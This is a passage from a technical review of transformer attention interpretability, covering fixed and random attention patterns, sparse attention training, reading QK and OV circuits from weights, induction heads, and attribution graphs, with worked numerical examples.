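where α_j is the head's preference for position j and ρ_{i−j} is its preference for a given distance. For 4,096 positions, these preferences take up 8,192 numbers, whereas a full pattern has more than eight million.

The smaller model's final perplexity was 0.77 per cent higher than an ordinary model's with a quarter of the heads fixed, and 2.5 per cent higher with half fixed. The increases at 1 billion parameters were 0.5 and 2.0 per cent, though the researchers trained each of the larger models only once. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase in perplexity from fixing a quarter of them. The least variable heads tended to be in earlier layers and to spread their attention widely. They gave 19 per cent of it to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41 per cent for other heads in the same layers.

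Fixing attention patterns did much less harm when the model could keep training afterwards. Fixing a quarter of the heads at any point between 25 and 60 per cent of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7 per cent, while doing so after training had finished raised it by 8.2 per cent. When training continued, the exact pattern hardly mattered. The researchers tested five kinds of fixed pattern, some of them random, and none raised perplexity by as much as 0.8 per cent with a quarter of the heads fixed. The model therefore seems to tolerate fixed patterns mostly because its other parts adjust to them.

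Removing heads entirely can raise perplexity only slightly more than fixing them. In the larger model, perplexity was 12.45 for the ordinary version, 12.51 with a quarter of the heads fixed, and 12.53 with a quarter deleted, though the researchers chose which heads to delete by a different measure. The small increase from fixing a quarter of the heads may therefore partly reflect that the model had more heads than it needed.

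Li and colleagues also tested the released model Qwen3-4B without further training. Fixing 10 per cent of its heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points, and fixing 20 or 30 per cent lowered it further.

In one experiment, fixing some heads' attention patterns improved recall, contrary to expectation. The researchers trained their 124-million-parameter models to look up values in lists of eight key-value pairs, then tested them on lists of 64. The model with a quarter of its heads fixed answered 54.4 per cent correctly, while the ordinary model and two models with deleted heads scored between 26 and 29 per cent. The fixed heads cannot search for a key, so the remaining heads must do that. Fixing heads in an ordinary model that had already learned the task gave no consistent benefit, so the improvement probably depends on how the other heads develop when trained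 alongside the fixed ones.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) assign constant weights to pairs of tokens, rather than to places in the text as in every constant pattern so far. For each head, they measured how much attention one token type, such as "was", gives on average to another, such as "October", when both are present. For a new text, they look up the averages for its tokens and rescale them to add up to one. If the averages for three tokens are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, their weights become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The resulting pattern varies with the tokens in the text, but it doesn't depend on anything earlier layers have computed about their context.

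The researchers put these averages into Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at different stages of training. Early in training, the replacement did not change the models' loss on real text. The losses of the original and modified models diverged around the time that induction heads appeared (heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it), and the gap then widened. Attention early in training can therefore be little more than a table of average preferences between tokens.

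Even in a fully trained model, the averages describe typical behaviour well. Adler and colleagues used them with the model's fixed weights to predict the average vector for each of the 1,000 most common tokens at every layer. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual averages (1 means the vectors point the same way) was above 0.9 in the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last. Predictions for the Llama models were less accurate.

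An average over many contexts can be accurate even if the model responds very differently in each one, so the researchers used these differences to find heads that respond to context. They ranked heads by how far their output departed from the average prediction. Heads already known for learning from the prompt ranked near the top, along with some that track position or content. To test the ranking, the researchers added the top heads' departures on one task to the model's activations on another prompt. The model then performed the first task on that prompt about as well as it did with an established method that tests heads by intervening on each one, although the ranking needed only a single run of the model.

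### Random queries and keys

A model that never has adaptable attention patterns might learn to do without them. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary transformers with two restricted kinds. In Frozen-QK, W_Q and W_K keep their random initial values while the other weights are trained. In MixiT, the attention pattern is a random matrix that stays the same for every input.

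Despite its name, Frozen-QK computes a new pattern for each text. Its scores are x_iᵀ B x_j, where B = W_Qᵀ W_K is fixed and random but the activations x_i and x_j are not. Training can therefore change the scores by changing the activations. Suppose a head has

B = [[0.3, −1.2], [0.8, 0.5]]

and a token with the vector (0, 1) has to choose between tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so without the division by √d the softmax gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If training changes (1, 0) to (5, 0), the first score becomes 4 and the weights become 0.97 and 0.03. The head now selects the first token almost exclusively, although neither W_Q nor W_K has changed.

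The table shows which abilities remain under each restriction. The results are accuracies in per cent, except for the two perplexities, which are converted from natural logarithms.

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 100 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
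| Adding modulo 599 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Memorising random pairs (small models) | 100 | 69 | 67 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Perplexity on educational web text (lower is better) | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

MixiT succeeds at arithmetic, where each digit has a regular place, and at judging reviews, where the overall choice of words often gives the answer. It fails when the position of the relevant token changes from one input to the next. In the lookup task, it does no better than guessing at random among the values in the list, which would be right about 13 per cent of the time. Frozen-QK solves the task with an induction head, even though its query and key matrices are never trained, but its performance drops sooner than an ordinary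 transformer's as the lists grow longer.

Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive at language modelling, but its perplexities are 34 and 12 per cent higher than the ordinary model's. The gap looks smaller in log perplexity, where Frozen-QK scores 3.07 and 3.16 and the ordinary model 2.78 and 3.05. MixiT's perplexities are about 160 and 180 per cent higher than the ordinary model's, so most of the benefit of attention in a language model depends on patterns that respond to the text. The models were small and trained on texts of 256 tokens, so it is unclear how well Frozen-QK would work at the size and context length of current systems.

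The memorisation results in the table come from models too small to store everything easily. Freezing the feed-forward layers instead of W_Q and W_K gave an accuracy of 19 per cent. That model had half as many trainable parameters, but it also stored less per parameter: 1.13 bits, compared with 2.25 for Frozen-QK and 2.98 for the ordinary transformer. The feed-forward layers therefore seem to contribute most to memorisation, although trained queries and keys also help.

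Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer of attention with random W_Q and W_K, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function of a bounded input sequence to any accuracy, as long as each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. The theorem does not bound the number of heads needed or guarantee that training would find the right values for the other parameters. They point out that the same argument fails for MixiT, because its fixed attention pattern makes the mixing step linear in the input.

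Frozen-QK also complicates attempts to understand a head from its own parameters. The W_Q and W_K of its induction heads keep their random initial values, so studying them in isolation would reveal nothing about what the heads do. That information is in the embeddings and earlier layers, which have learned to produce activations that give the right attention scores. Ordinary transformers train W_Q and W_K too, but training need not encode a head's function there instead of in the activations.

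A model may need adaptable attention patterns in only some of its layers. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) reports on language models with several simplified kinds of attention, including kinds with random or fixed queries and keys. Models that used a simplified kind in every layer did poorly, but those that alternated it with ordinary attention performed about as well as standard transformers. Removing the simplified layers made the models much worse, so these layers must have contributed something. Similarly, in the hybrids of linear and softmax attention, a few softmax layers restored most of what the linear layers lacked.

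### Training a model to use fewer connections

In most of these experiments, the pattern lost some or all of its ability to respond to the text. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, kept that ability but trained existing models to use as few connections as possible. Since softmax weights are never exactly zero, the researchers added a gate g_ij to each connection:

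g_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j), and 0 otherwise

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j g_ij A_ij v_j

Here σ is the logistic function, so a dot product of 0 gives the gate an even chance of opening, and a dot product of −6 gives it a chance of about 1 in 400. Closing a gate removes the connection. The other weights do not increase to compensate, so a head can close all its gates and write nothing.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the model's average loss stays below a target τ:

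minimise Σ σ(q_i · k_j), subject to L ≤ τ

The sum runs over all connections in all heads. A multiplier on the loss enforces the condition. When the loss exceeds τ, the multiplier grows and training puts more weight on prediction. When the loss is below τ, the multiplier shrinks and training closes more gates. The researchers set τ slightly above each model's original loss, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo-7B, which allowed perplexity to rise by about 2 and 4 per cent respectively. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B, each on a single processor.

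Afterwards, GPT-2 used an average of 0.22 per cent of its connections, and OLMo-7B used 0.44 per cent. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests. The percentages are hard to compare because the researchers trained GPT-2 on texts of only 64 tokens and OLMo-7B on texts of 512. In a text of 64 tokens, a head can connect 2,080 pairs of positions, and 0.22 per cent of that is between four and five. In 512 tokens it can connect 131,328 pairs, and 0.44 per cent of that is about 578, or slightly more than one per token. Relative to text length, a head in OLMo-7B therefore has on average about sixteen times as many open connections as a head in GPT-2.

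Draye and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B with contexts of 8,192 tokens. The sparse model used about 0.4 per cent of its connections. It scored 0.919 and 0.922 on two tests of finding an item hidden in a long text, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for an ordinary version trained on the same data. At this length, 0.4 per cent works out to about 16 connections per token for each head, which a person might still find hard to follow.

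The sparse models were easier to analyse. In one test, GPT-2 had to copy a series of letters, and the researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for at least 90 per cent of its preference for the correct next letter. To rank the heads, they replaced each one's activations with those from a slightly altered prompt and measured the effect on the answer. This set had 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. On other tasks, such as working out from a sentence which of two people received a gift, the sparse versions of GPT-2 and OLMo-7B needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

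They then compared attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt, for the two versions of GPT-2. Any link between features in different positions passes through attention heads, often dozens of them. In ten such graphs, accounting for 90 per cent of the influence along a link took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. For the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', five heads in the sparse model carried 80 per cent of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Tracing the links in one graph through the heads took several minutes instead of several hours, because a closed connection contributes exactly nothing.

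Letting heads write nothing also seems to have changed where they attend. In the later layers of the original GPT-2, much of the attention goes to the first token of the text. In the sparse version, this almost disappears from layer 5 onwards. The gates probably made it unnecessary, because a softmax head has to put its attention somewhere even when there is nothing useful to move, and it often puts it on the first token.

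### From the altered model back to the original

Draye and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in ordinary attention may be redundant. The original model may still have used the connections they removed. Suppose the correct word scores four points above the next-highest word because two heads each contribute two points. If we delete one head, the correct word still leads by two, so the model makes the same prediction even though both heads had contributed to it. Further training can also raise the remaining head's contribution to four points, leaving no sign that the model ever used the other head.

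Draye and colleagues compared the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 on two tasks to see how much of the original structure survived. The heads that mattered most in one version overlapped by 40 to 50 per cent with those that mattered most in the other. The researchers also compared each sparse head's open connections on ordinary text with the same number of the strongest connections in the corresponding original head. These individual connections overlapped much less, by only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly paired heads. The researchers accept that the sparse model is not a pruned copy of the original, and say they did not aim to preserve the original circuits.

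A circuit in the sparse model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers would have to test it there. Deploying the sparse model instead would avoid this problem, but the developer would still have to check that it had not lost uncommon abilities. Average loss can hide such a failure, since a rise of 0.02 could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere or an extra loss of 2 on one token in a hundred.

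Replacing patterns without retraining gives more direct evidence about the original model, but the results can still mislead. A small drop in performance may mean that a head's pattern rarely matters, or that other heads can take over. A large drop may mean that the model depended on the computed pattern, or that later layers received activations unlike any in training. Either explanation for a large drop could apply to the 8.2 per cent increase that Li and colleagues measured without further training. Their increase of about 0.7 per cent with continued training instead measures how well a transformer can learn to work with a quarter of its patterns fixed.

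After sparse training, the connections still vary with the input and are not stored as weights. The gates depend on the queries and keys, so the few connections that a sparse head opens can differ from text to text, and identifying them requires running the model.

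## Reading circuits from the weights alone

A head's connections change from text to text, but the rule for computing them is fixed in its parameters. Elhage and colleagues tried to read such rules directly from the parameters of very small transformers. For a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, they could write out everything it had learned as tables. Such tables are not enough for a model with two attention layers, because the connections in the first layer help determine those in the second.

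### Two tables for each head

Let W_E stand for a language model's embedding table. At the end, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next, called a logit. With a single attention layer in between, the logits at position i are

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

where t_i is a list with a 1 for the token at position i and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term passes through one head and comes from one source position.

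A head's parameters affect the logits only through two products of matrices, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

QK table: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV table: W_U W_O W_V W_E

The QK table contains the attention score of every possible token for every other. The OV table contains the amount by which attending to a token raises or lowers each logit. To work out the model's prediction for a text, one looks up the scores of its tokens, applies the softmax and adds up the matching columns of the OV tables. (This leaves out position, which a few heads in these models respond to more than they respond to the tokens.)

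Together the tables describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A source token appears earlier in the text, the current token attends to it, and the head raises the logit of a third token. One head, for example, raises "nes" when the current token is "K" and "Israel" appears earlier, as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Another common pattern comes from how the vocabulary splits words. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads therefore attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raise "alph".

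In most of the large entries that Elhage and colleagues examined, the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. To count the heads that copy in this way, they used the eigenvalues of the OV table. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v for which Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If λ is positive, the head raises the logits of a group of tokens when it attends to that same group. The eigenvalues were mostly positive in 10 of the model's 12 heads, whereas a random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

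The eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they do not prove that a head copies every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens with this OV table:

[[−1, −3], [2, 4]]

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist. They also inspected the tables directly and reached the same conclusion about the heads.

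### An error the tables predict

The strongest argument for reading weights this way is that the tables show mistakes as well as abilities. A head's effect on a skip-trigram is the product of two numbers. One depends on the source and current tokens and the other on the source and next tokens, so neither depends on all three.

Suppose a head helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Let the current token "in" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and let "at" give it 0.4. Let the OV table raise "mind" by 4 and "bay" by 3 whenever the head attends fully to "keep". The head then adds these amounts to the logits:

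| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and no choice of positive numbers would make it promote only the two correct phrases. An increase of 1.5 multiplies the odds of "bay" by about 4.5, relative to a token the head does not affect. Two heads could avoid the error by handling the phrases separately, and the direct term could offset it for "bay" by lowering that token after every "in".

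Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the tables. They describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked, and did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance. Even so, the weights show the "keep … in bay" error and its cause, while someone who only watched the model's behaviour would have no obvious reason to test that phrase.

They compare understanding this model to understanding a very large linear regression. The procedure is fully understood, but the tables contain far more than anyone can keep in mind.

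### How heads combine across layers

In a two-layer model, the second layer reads vectors that the first has already changed. Take one head from each layer. Let the first have the attention pattern P and the OV circuit M, and let the second have the pattern A, the QK circuit B and the OV circuit N. If e_j is the embedding of the token at position j, the second head receives

x_j = e_j + Σ_l P_jl M e_l

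The sum contains information that the first head moved to position j from earlier positions l. The second head can use this information in its values, keys or queries.

In value composition, the second head moves the information on. What travels from position l to position i by way of both heads is

(Σ_j A_ij P_jl) N M e_l

The matrix N M is fixed, and the bracket is a mixing weight that combines the two heads' patterns. The two heads therefore behave like one additional head with its own pattern and OV circuit, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Two layers of 12 heads each have 144 virtual heads, although together these contributed little to the predictions of the two-layer model the researchers studied.

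Key composition has a different effect. The second head's score is x_iᵀ B x_j, and the part that comes from the first head's contribution to the key is

Σ_l P_jl e_iᵀ B M e_l

We can compute B M in advance, and it gives a fixed number for each pair of tokens. But this sum contributes to the score that goes through the softmax, so a token at position l can change the strength of the connection between two other positions, i and j. Query composition does the same by changing x_i. Neither kind of composition can be written as one fixed matrix multiplied by a mixing weight, because the first attention pattern helps produce the second.

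To find out which heads combine, Elhage and colleagues calculated a composition score from the weights. For keys it is

‖B M‖ / (‖B‖ ‖M‖)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the first head writes only into directions that the second head's keys ignore. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices and found that several second-layer heads had strong key composition with one first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token.

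They later found an error in the software that computed these scores. The software had reordered the matrices to save time, which is harmless for eigenvalues but not for this norm. For example, if F = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and G = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], then FG has a norm of 1 and GF has a norm of 0. The corrected scores confirmed the importance of the previous-token head, but also showed that two of the second-layer heads relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

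### Induction heads

These second-layer heads were induction heads. The first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so each of the induction head's keys contains the previous token, while its query contains the current one. When a key and query match, the induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its OV circuit raises the logit of that following token.

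Suppose an induction head's score for position j is 4 when the token before j is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. The current token is the last of four.

| Sequence | Scores from position 4 | Weights into position 4 | Token with most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, a | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0.02, 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 | b |
| b, a, c, a | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.95, 0.02 | c |
| d, b, c, a | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | None |

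The first and last rows differ only at position 1. The connection from position 2 to position 4 joins the same two tokens at the same distance in both rows, but its weight is 0.95 in one and 0.25 in the other. The score itself changes from 4 to 0. This could not happen in a one-layer model, where the score of a for b is a single entry in the QK table.

The weights contain the rule "attend to the token after an earlier copy of this one", but not the connection from position 2 to position 4, which is strong only if the text includes a copy in the right place. When there is no earlier copy, the trained heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and have little effect.

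Elhage and colleagues tested the rule on random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually go together could not help. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The researchers also examined the weights. Induction requires the key-composition term to match identical tokens and the OV circuit to copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did in every induction head. The researchers had chosen these heads for their large key composition, which does not guarantee positive eigenvalues.

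However, this discovery relied on attention patterns as well as weights. The composition scores identified the heads, the attention patterns on real text suggested what they did, and the eigenvalues confirmed it.

### Obstacles in larger models

Even in a one-layer model, the largest entries in a QK table can be misleading, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores for the same query. Suppose one current token gives the only two sources scores of 9 and 8, while another gives them 2 and −2. The first token's attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the second's are 0.98 and 0.02. The second token's attention is far more selective, but a search for large entries would find the first. One can therefore compare sources for one query, but Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to put different queries on the same scale.

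The tables are easier to analyze than their size suggests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table has 2.5 billion entries, but a head of width 64 in a 768-dimensional residual stream has only 196,608 parameters. The table follows from those parameters, and its rank is at most 64. It shares its nonzero eigenvalues with a 64 × 64 matrix, so a computer can find them quickly. A person still needs a shorter description to understand the table.

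Feed-forward layers are a more serious obstacle. They contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their nonlinear functions prevent us from multiplying out the path from one head to another. Suppose two heads send −1 and 2 to a unit that adds its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The unit outputs 1, but processing each input separately and adding the results would give 2. The effect of one path therefore depends on the inputs from the others. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their method could be applied to even less than the remaining third of a large model, because many attention heads interact with feed-forward layers.

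Normalisation interferes less. Before the first attention layer, one can apply it to each token's embedding in advance. In later layers, it divides the two vectors in a score by factors s_i and s_j:

x_iᵀ B x_j / (s_i s_j)

These factors are positive, so they cannot change a score's sign. But s_j differs between sources, so it can change which source scores highest. The value of s_j depends on everything earlier layers have written at the source position.

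Many current models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The QK circuit then becomes

W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K

where τ is the distance between the two positions and R_τ is the corresponding rotation. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), and the rotation is 30 degrees per token. Their score is 1 at distance 0, falls to 0 at distance 3, and reaches −1 at distance 6. The same two tokens can therefore attract or repel attention depending on how far apart they are. In practice a head has many pairs of dimensions that rotate at different speeds.

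With this encoding, the rule can still be read from the weights because R_τ is known in advance, but it takes a separate table for each distance instead of a single table. For a context of 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, those tables hold more than a trillion entries per head, so researchers need a more compact way to describe the rule.

### Inferring what a head moves

The OV circuit is easier to study than the QK circuit because it has no softmax and does not depend on the distance between tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, used it to look for 20 relations in six language models of up to 70 billion parameters. For "country to capital", they computed each head's OV table and counted how often the tokens the head promoted most for a country included its capital. They classed a head as implementing a relation if it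 passed this test for at least 15 per cent of the relation's pairs.

To check the results, they then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and measured how often each head's actual output promoted the right answer. For Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and the score from the weights was 0.85 for "country to capital". For "word to last letter", it was 0.67 when they made each head attend only to the word in question. When the head computed its own attention pattern, the correlation was only 0.36, so the score predicted the head's actual output poorly.

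They also removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, at most 150 in Pythia 12B. The control tasks involved other relations, and the table gives accuracies as percentages.

| Relation | All heads | Without the identified heads | Without random heads | Control tasks before and after removing the identified heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89, 90 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83, 79 |
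| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92, 63 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91, 74 |
| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95, 88 |

The method therefore used the weights to find heads that the model needed for these relations. Removing the heads for capitals had a very specific effect, but removing those for comparatives also damaged other abilities. In GPT-2 small, the method found all the name-copying heads that researchers had previously identified in a circuit, and 25 more heads with similar functions.

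For a broader survey, Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o each head's most prominent mappings and asked it to describe any pattern. It found a pattern in 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, but in far fewer of those in early layers, where a head's output may not correspond to particular words. People checked GPT-4o's judgements of whether there was a pattern and found 80 per cent of them correct.

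Many heads implement several relations, and some suppress a token instead of promoting it. The OV circuit shows which effects are possible but does not determine which will occur in a given text. Elhelo and Geva note that their method does not cover the QK circuit, which does determine this, and they leave it for others to examine.

### Breaking the QK circuit into smaller rules

Singular value decomposition provides a more compact description of a QK circuit. It writes the fixed matrix B as a sum of simple parts, so that each attention score becomes

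x_iᵀ B x_j = Σ_r σ_r (x_i · u_r)(x_j · v_r)

Each term raises the score by an amount proportional to σ_r when the query position has a component along u_r and the source position has one of the same sign along v_r. *SVD-Attention* (2026) points out that the number of terms cannot exceed the head's width. Answering its next question, whether real inputs use all of them, requires data.

The same decomposition of an OV circuit gives pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it without data to CLIP, a model that relates images to text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that Merullo and colleagues found that heads in language models communicate through a small number of such directions. It also reports that Kamoda and colleagues examined the QK circuits in the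 first layer of GPT-2 small, without running the model, to explain how it joins pieces of words. The vocabulary tables still apply in the first layer because it acts directly on embeddings, but directions in later layers have no such ready-made meaning.

The properties a model represents need not be at right angles to one another, as singular vectors are. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore trained a different decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divides each weight matrix into many rank-one parts, and a separate network learns to predict which parts matter for each token. Removing any combination of the other parts, even one chosen to do the most damage, should barely change the model's output.

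For attention, each pair of a query part c and a key part c′ contributes

(x_i · a_c) g_cc′(τ) (x_j · b_c′)

to a head's score. The vectors a_c and b_c′ and the number g_cc′(τ) come from the weights, and g also depends on distance because the model uses rotary encoding. The second attention layer had 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts, which make 720 possible pairs. The researchers plotted the strength of each pair at different distances.

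One pair of query and key parts was strongest at short distances in several heads. Its parts mattered on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, which suggested a general rule to attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect. They would probably have missed part of this mechanism by studying only the head with the strongest previous-token pattern.

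Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacts strongly with a key part for "it", which helps detect phrases such as "it is". In "he was excited", the query part responds strongly to "was" but usually has no important effect, because the text has no "it" or "there" to match. The interaction can also wrongly connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The decomposition is less complete than these examples suggest. With all parts present, the model's loss was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. With only the parts that the method considered important, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, about the same as the original model's loss after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. When the researchers spent more computation searching for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts, the output eventually stopped resembling the original. They argue that complete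 resistance to such attacks would also be undesirable, but do not know exactly how much resistance is enough.

Besides the weights, the method needs text to train the decomposition and activations to determine whether a pair usually raises or lowers the score. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use activations because weights can be decomposed in many ways. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of vvᵀ over the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also over (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). They choose parts that read or write features found in the activations, and have applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model.

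Even a perfect decomposition of W_Q and W_K could fail to reveal a head's function if training had encoded that function in earlier layers instead, as in the Frozen-QK models.

### Models trained to have few weights

To make the weights themselves easier to read, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most parameters to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand parameters was nonzero. The sparse attention that Draye and colleagues trained instead limits connections between positions, not the number of nonzero parameters.

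For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The model could still do the task when they replaced every activation outside a circuit with its average, but performance fell severely when they removed only the circuit.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early feed-forward layer has one unit that detects opening quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first unit as its key and the second as its value. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies the mark's type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections between units.

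Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to find such circuits by following the nonzero weights, without examples of the task. They are optimistic about the quotation circuit because its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. They are less optimistic about the other two circuits they studied in detail, whose main components have 100 and 283 connections. They found all three with searches that used task examples, and chose them because they looked simple.

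The circuit with 283 connections decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and another treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. As with "keep … in bay", knowing the mechanism revealed an error that people might not have thought to look for.

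*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether individual weights have a recognisable function. The researchers set one feed-forward weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, which the researchers tested on new text. The rules were reliable for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, but for only 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Most weights had no reliable rule even in the sparse models, and the study did not include attention weights.

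Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems, and propose using them to find mechanisms that researchers can then look for in ordinary models.

### From a rule to a connection

The rules in these studies specify what must be present at two positions for one to attend to the other, and sometimes how far apart the positions may be. The weights alone determine these conditions. In the first attention layer, we can check them by looking up the tokens. In later layers, we have to run the model on the text up to that layer to get the vectors the conditions apply to. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) therefore combines the singular vectors of the QK circuit with the vectors that enter each head.

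## Tracing circuits on single prompts

The strength of a connection depends on vectors the model computes as it runs, so many researchers trace one prompt at a time. They run the model, record its activations and work backwards from its answer. They usually treat the recorded attention patterns as constants. This makes tracing much easier, but it leaves out why each head attended where it did, which is the main thing to explain on many prompts.

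### Holding the pattern constant

The nonlinear part of an attention head is the calculation of its pattern. After that, the head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds up the results. Elhage and colleagues therefore analysed their small models with a frozen attention pattern: run the model once, record every A, and hold those numbers constant while studying the rest. Take an attention-only model with two layers, and let H_1 be the map that the first layer's heads jointly apply to the vectors at all positions:

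H_1 = Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_O^h W_V^h

H_2 is the same for the second layer. The model's logits for a list of tokens t are then

W_U (I + H_2)(I + H_1) W_E t = W_U W_E t + W_U H_1 W_E t + W_U H_2 W_E t + W_U H_2 H_1 W_E t

The identity I represents the residual stream, which carries every vector past the heads unchanged. With H_1 and H_2 constant, each term is linear in the tokens, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from individual tokens. With 12 heads in each layer, the four terms contain 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 paths from the tokens to the logits.

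The equation holds only for the recorded run. For the sequence a, b, a, the toy head with identity matrices gave the tokens weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. If we freeze those weights and change the first token to b, the head produces (0.42, 0.58), but the real head would recompute its weights and produce (0.58, 0.42). The frozen head reproduces the original output exactly, but after this change it gives more weight to b, while the real head gives more to a.

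### Attribution graphs

Most language models also have feed-forward layers, which stay nonlinear when the attention patterns are frozen. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for these layers called a cross-layer transcoder. It reproduces the layers' outputs using features, only about a hundred of which are active at each token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

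When the largest transcoder replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer test model, the model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder missed as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation layers. The resulting model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and its features affect one another linearly.

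An attribution graph shows these effects. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

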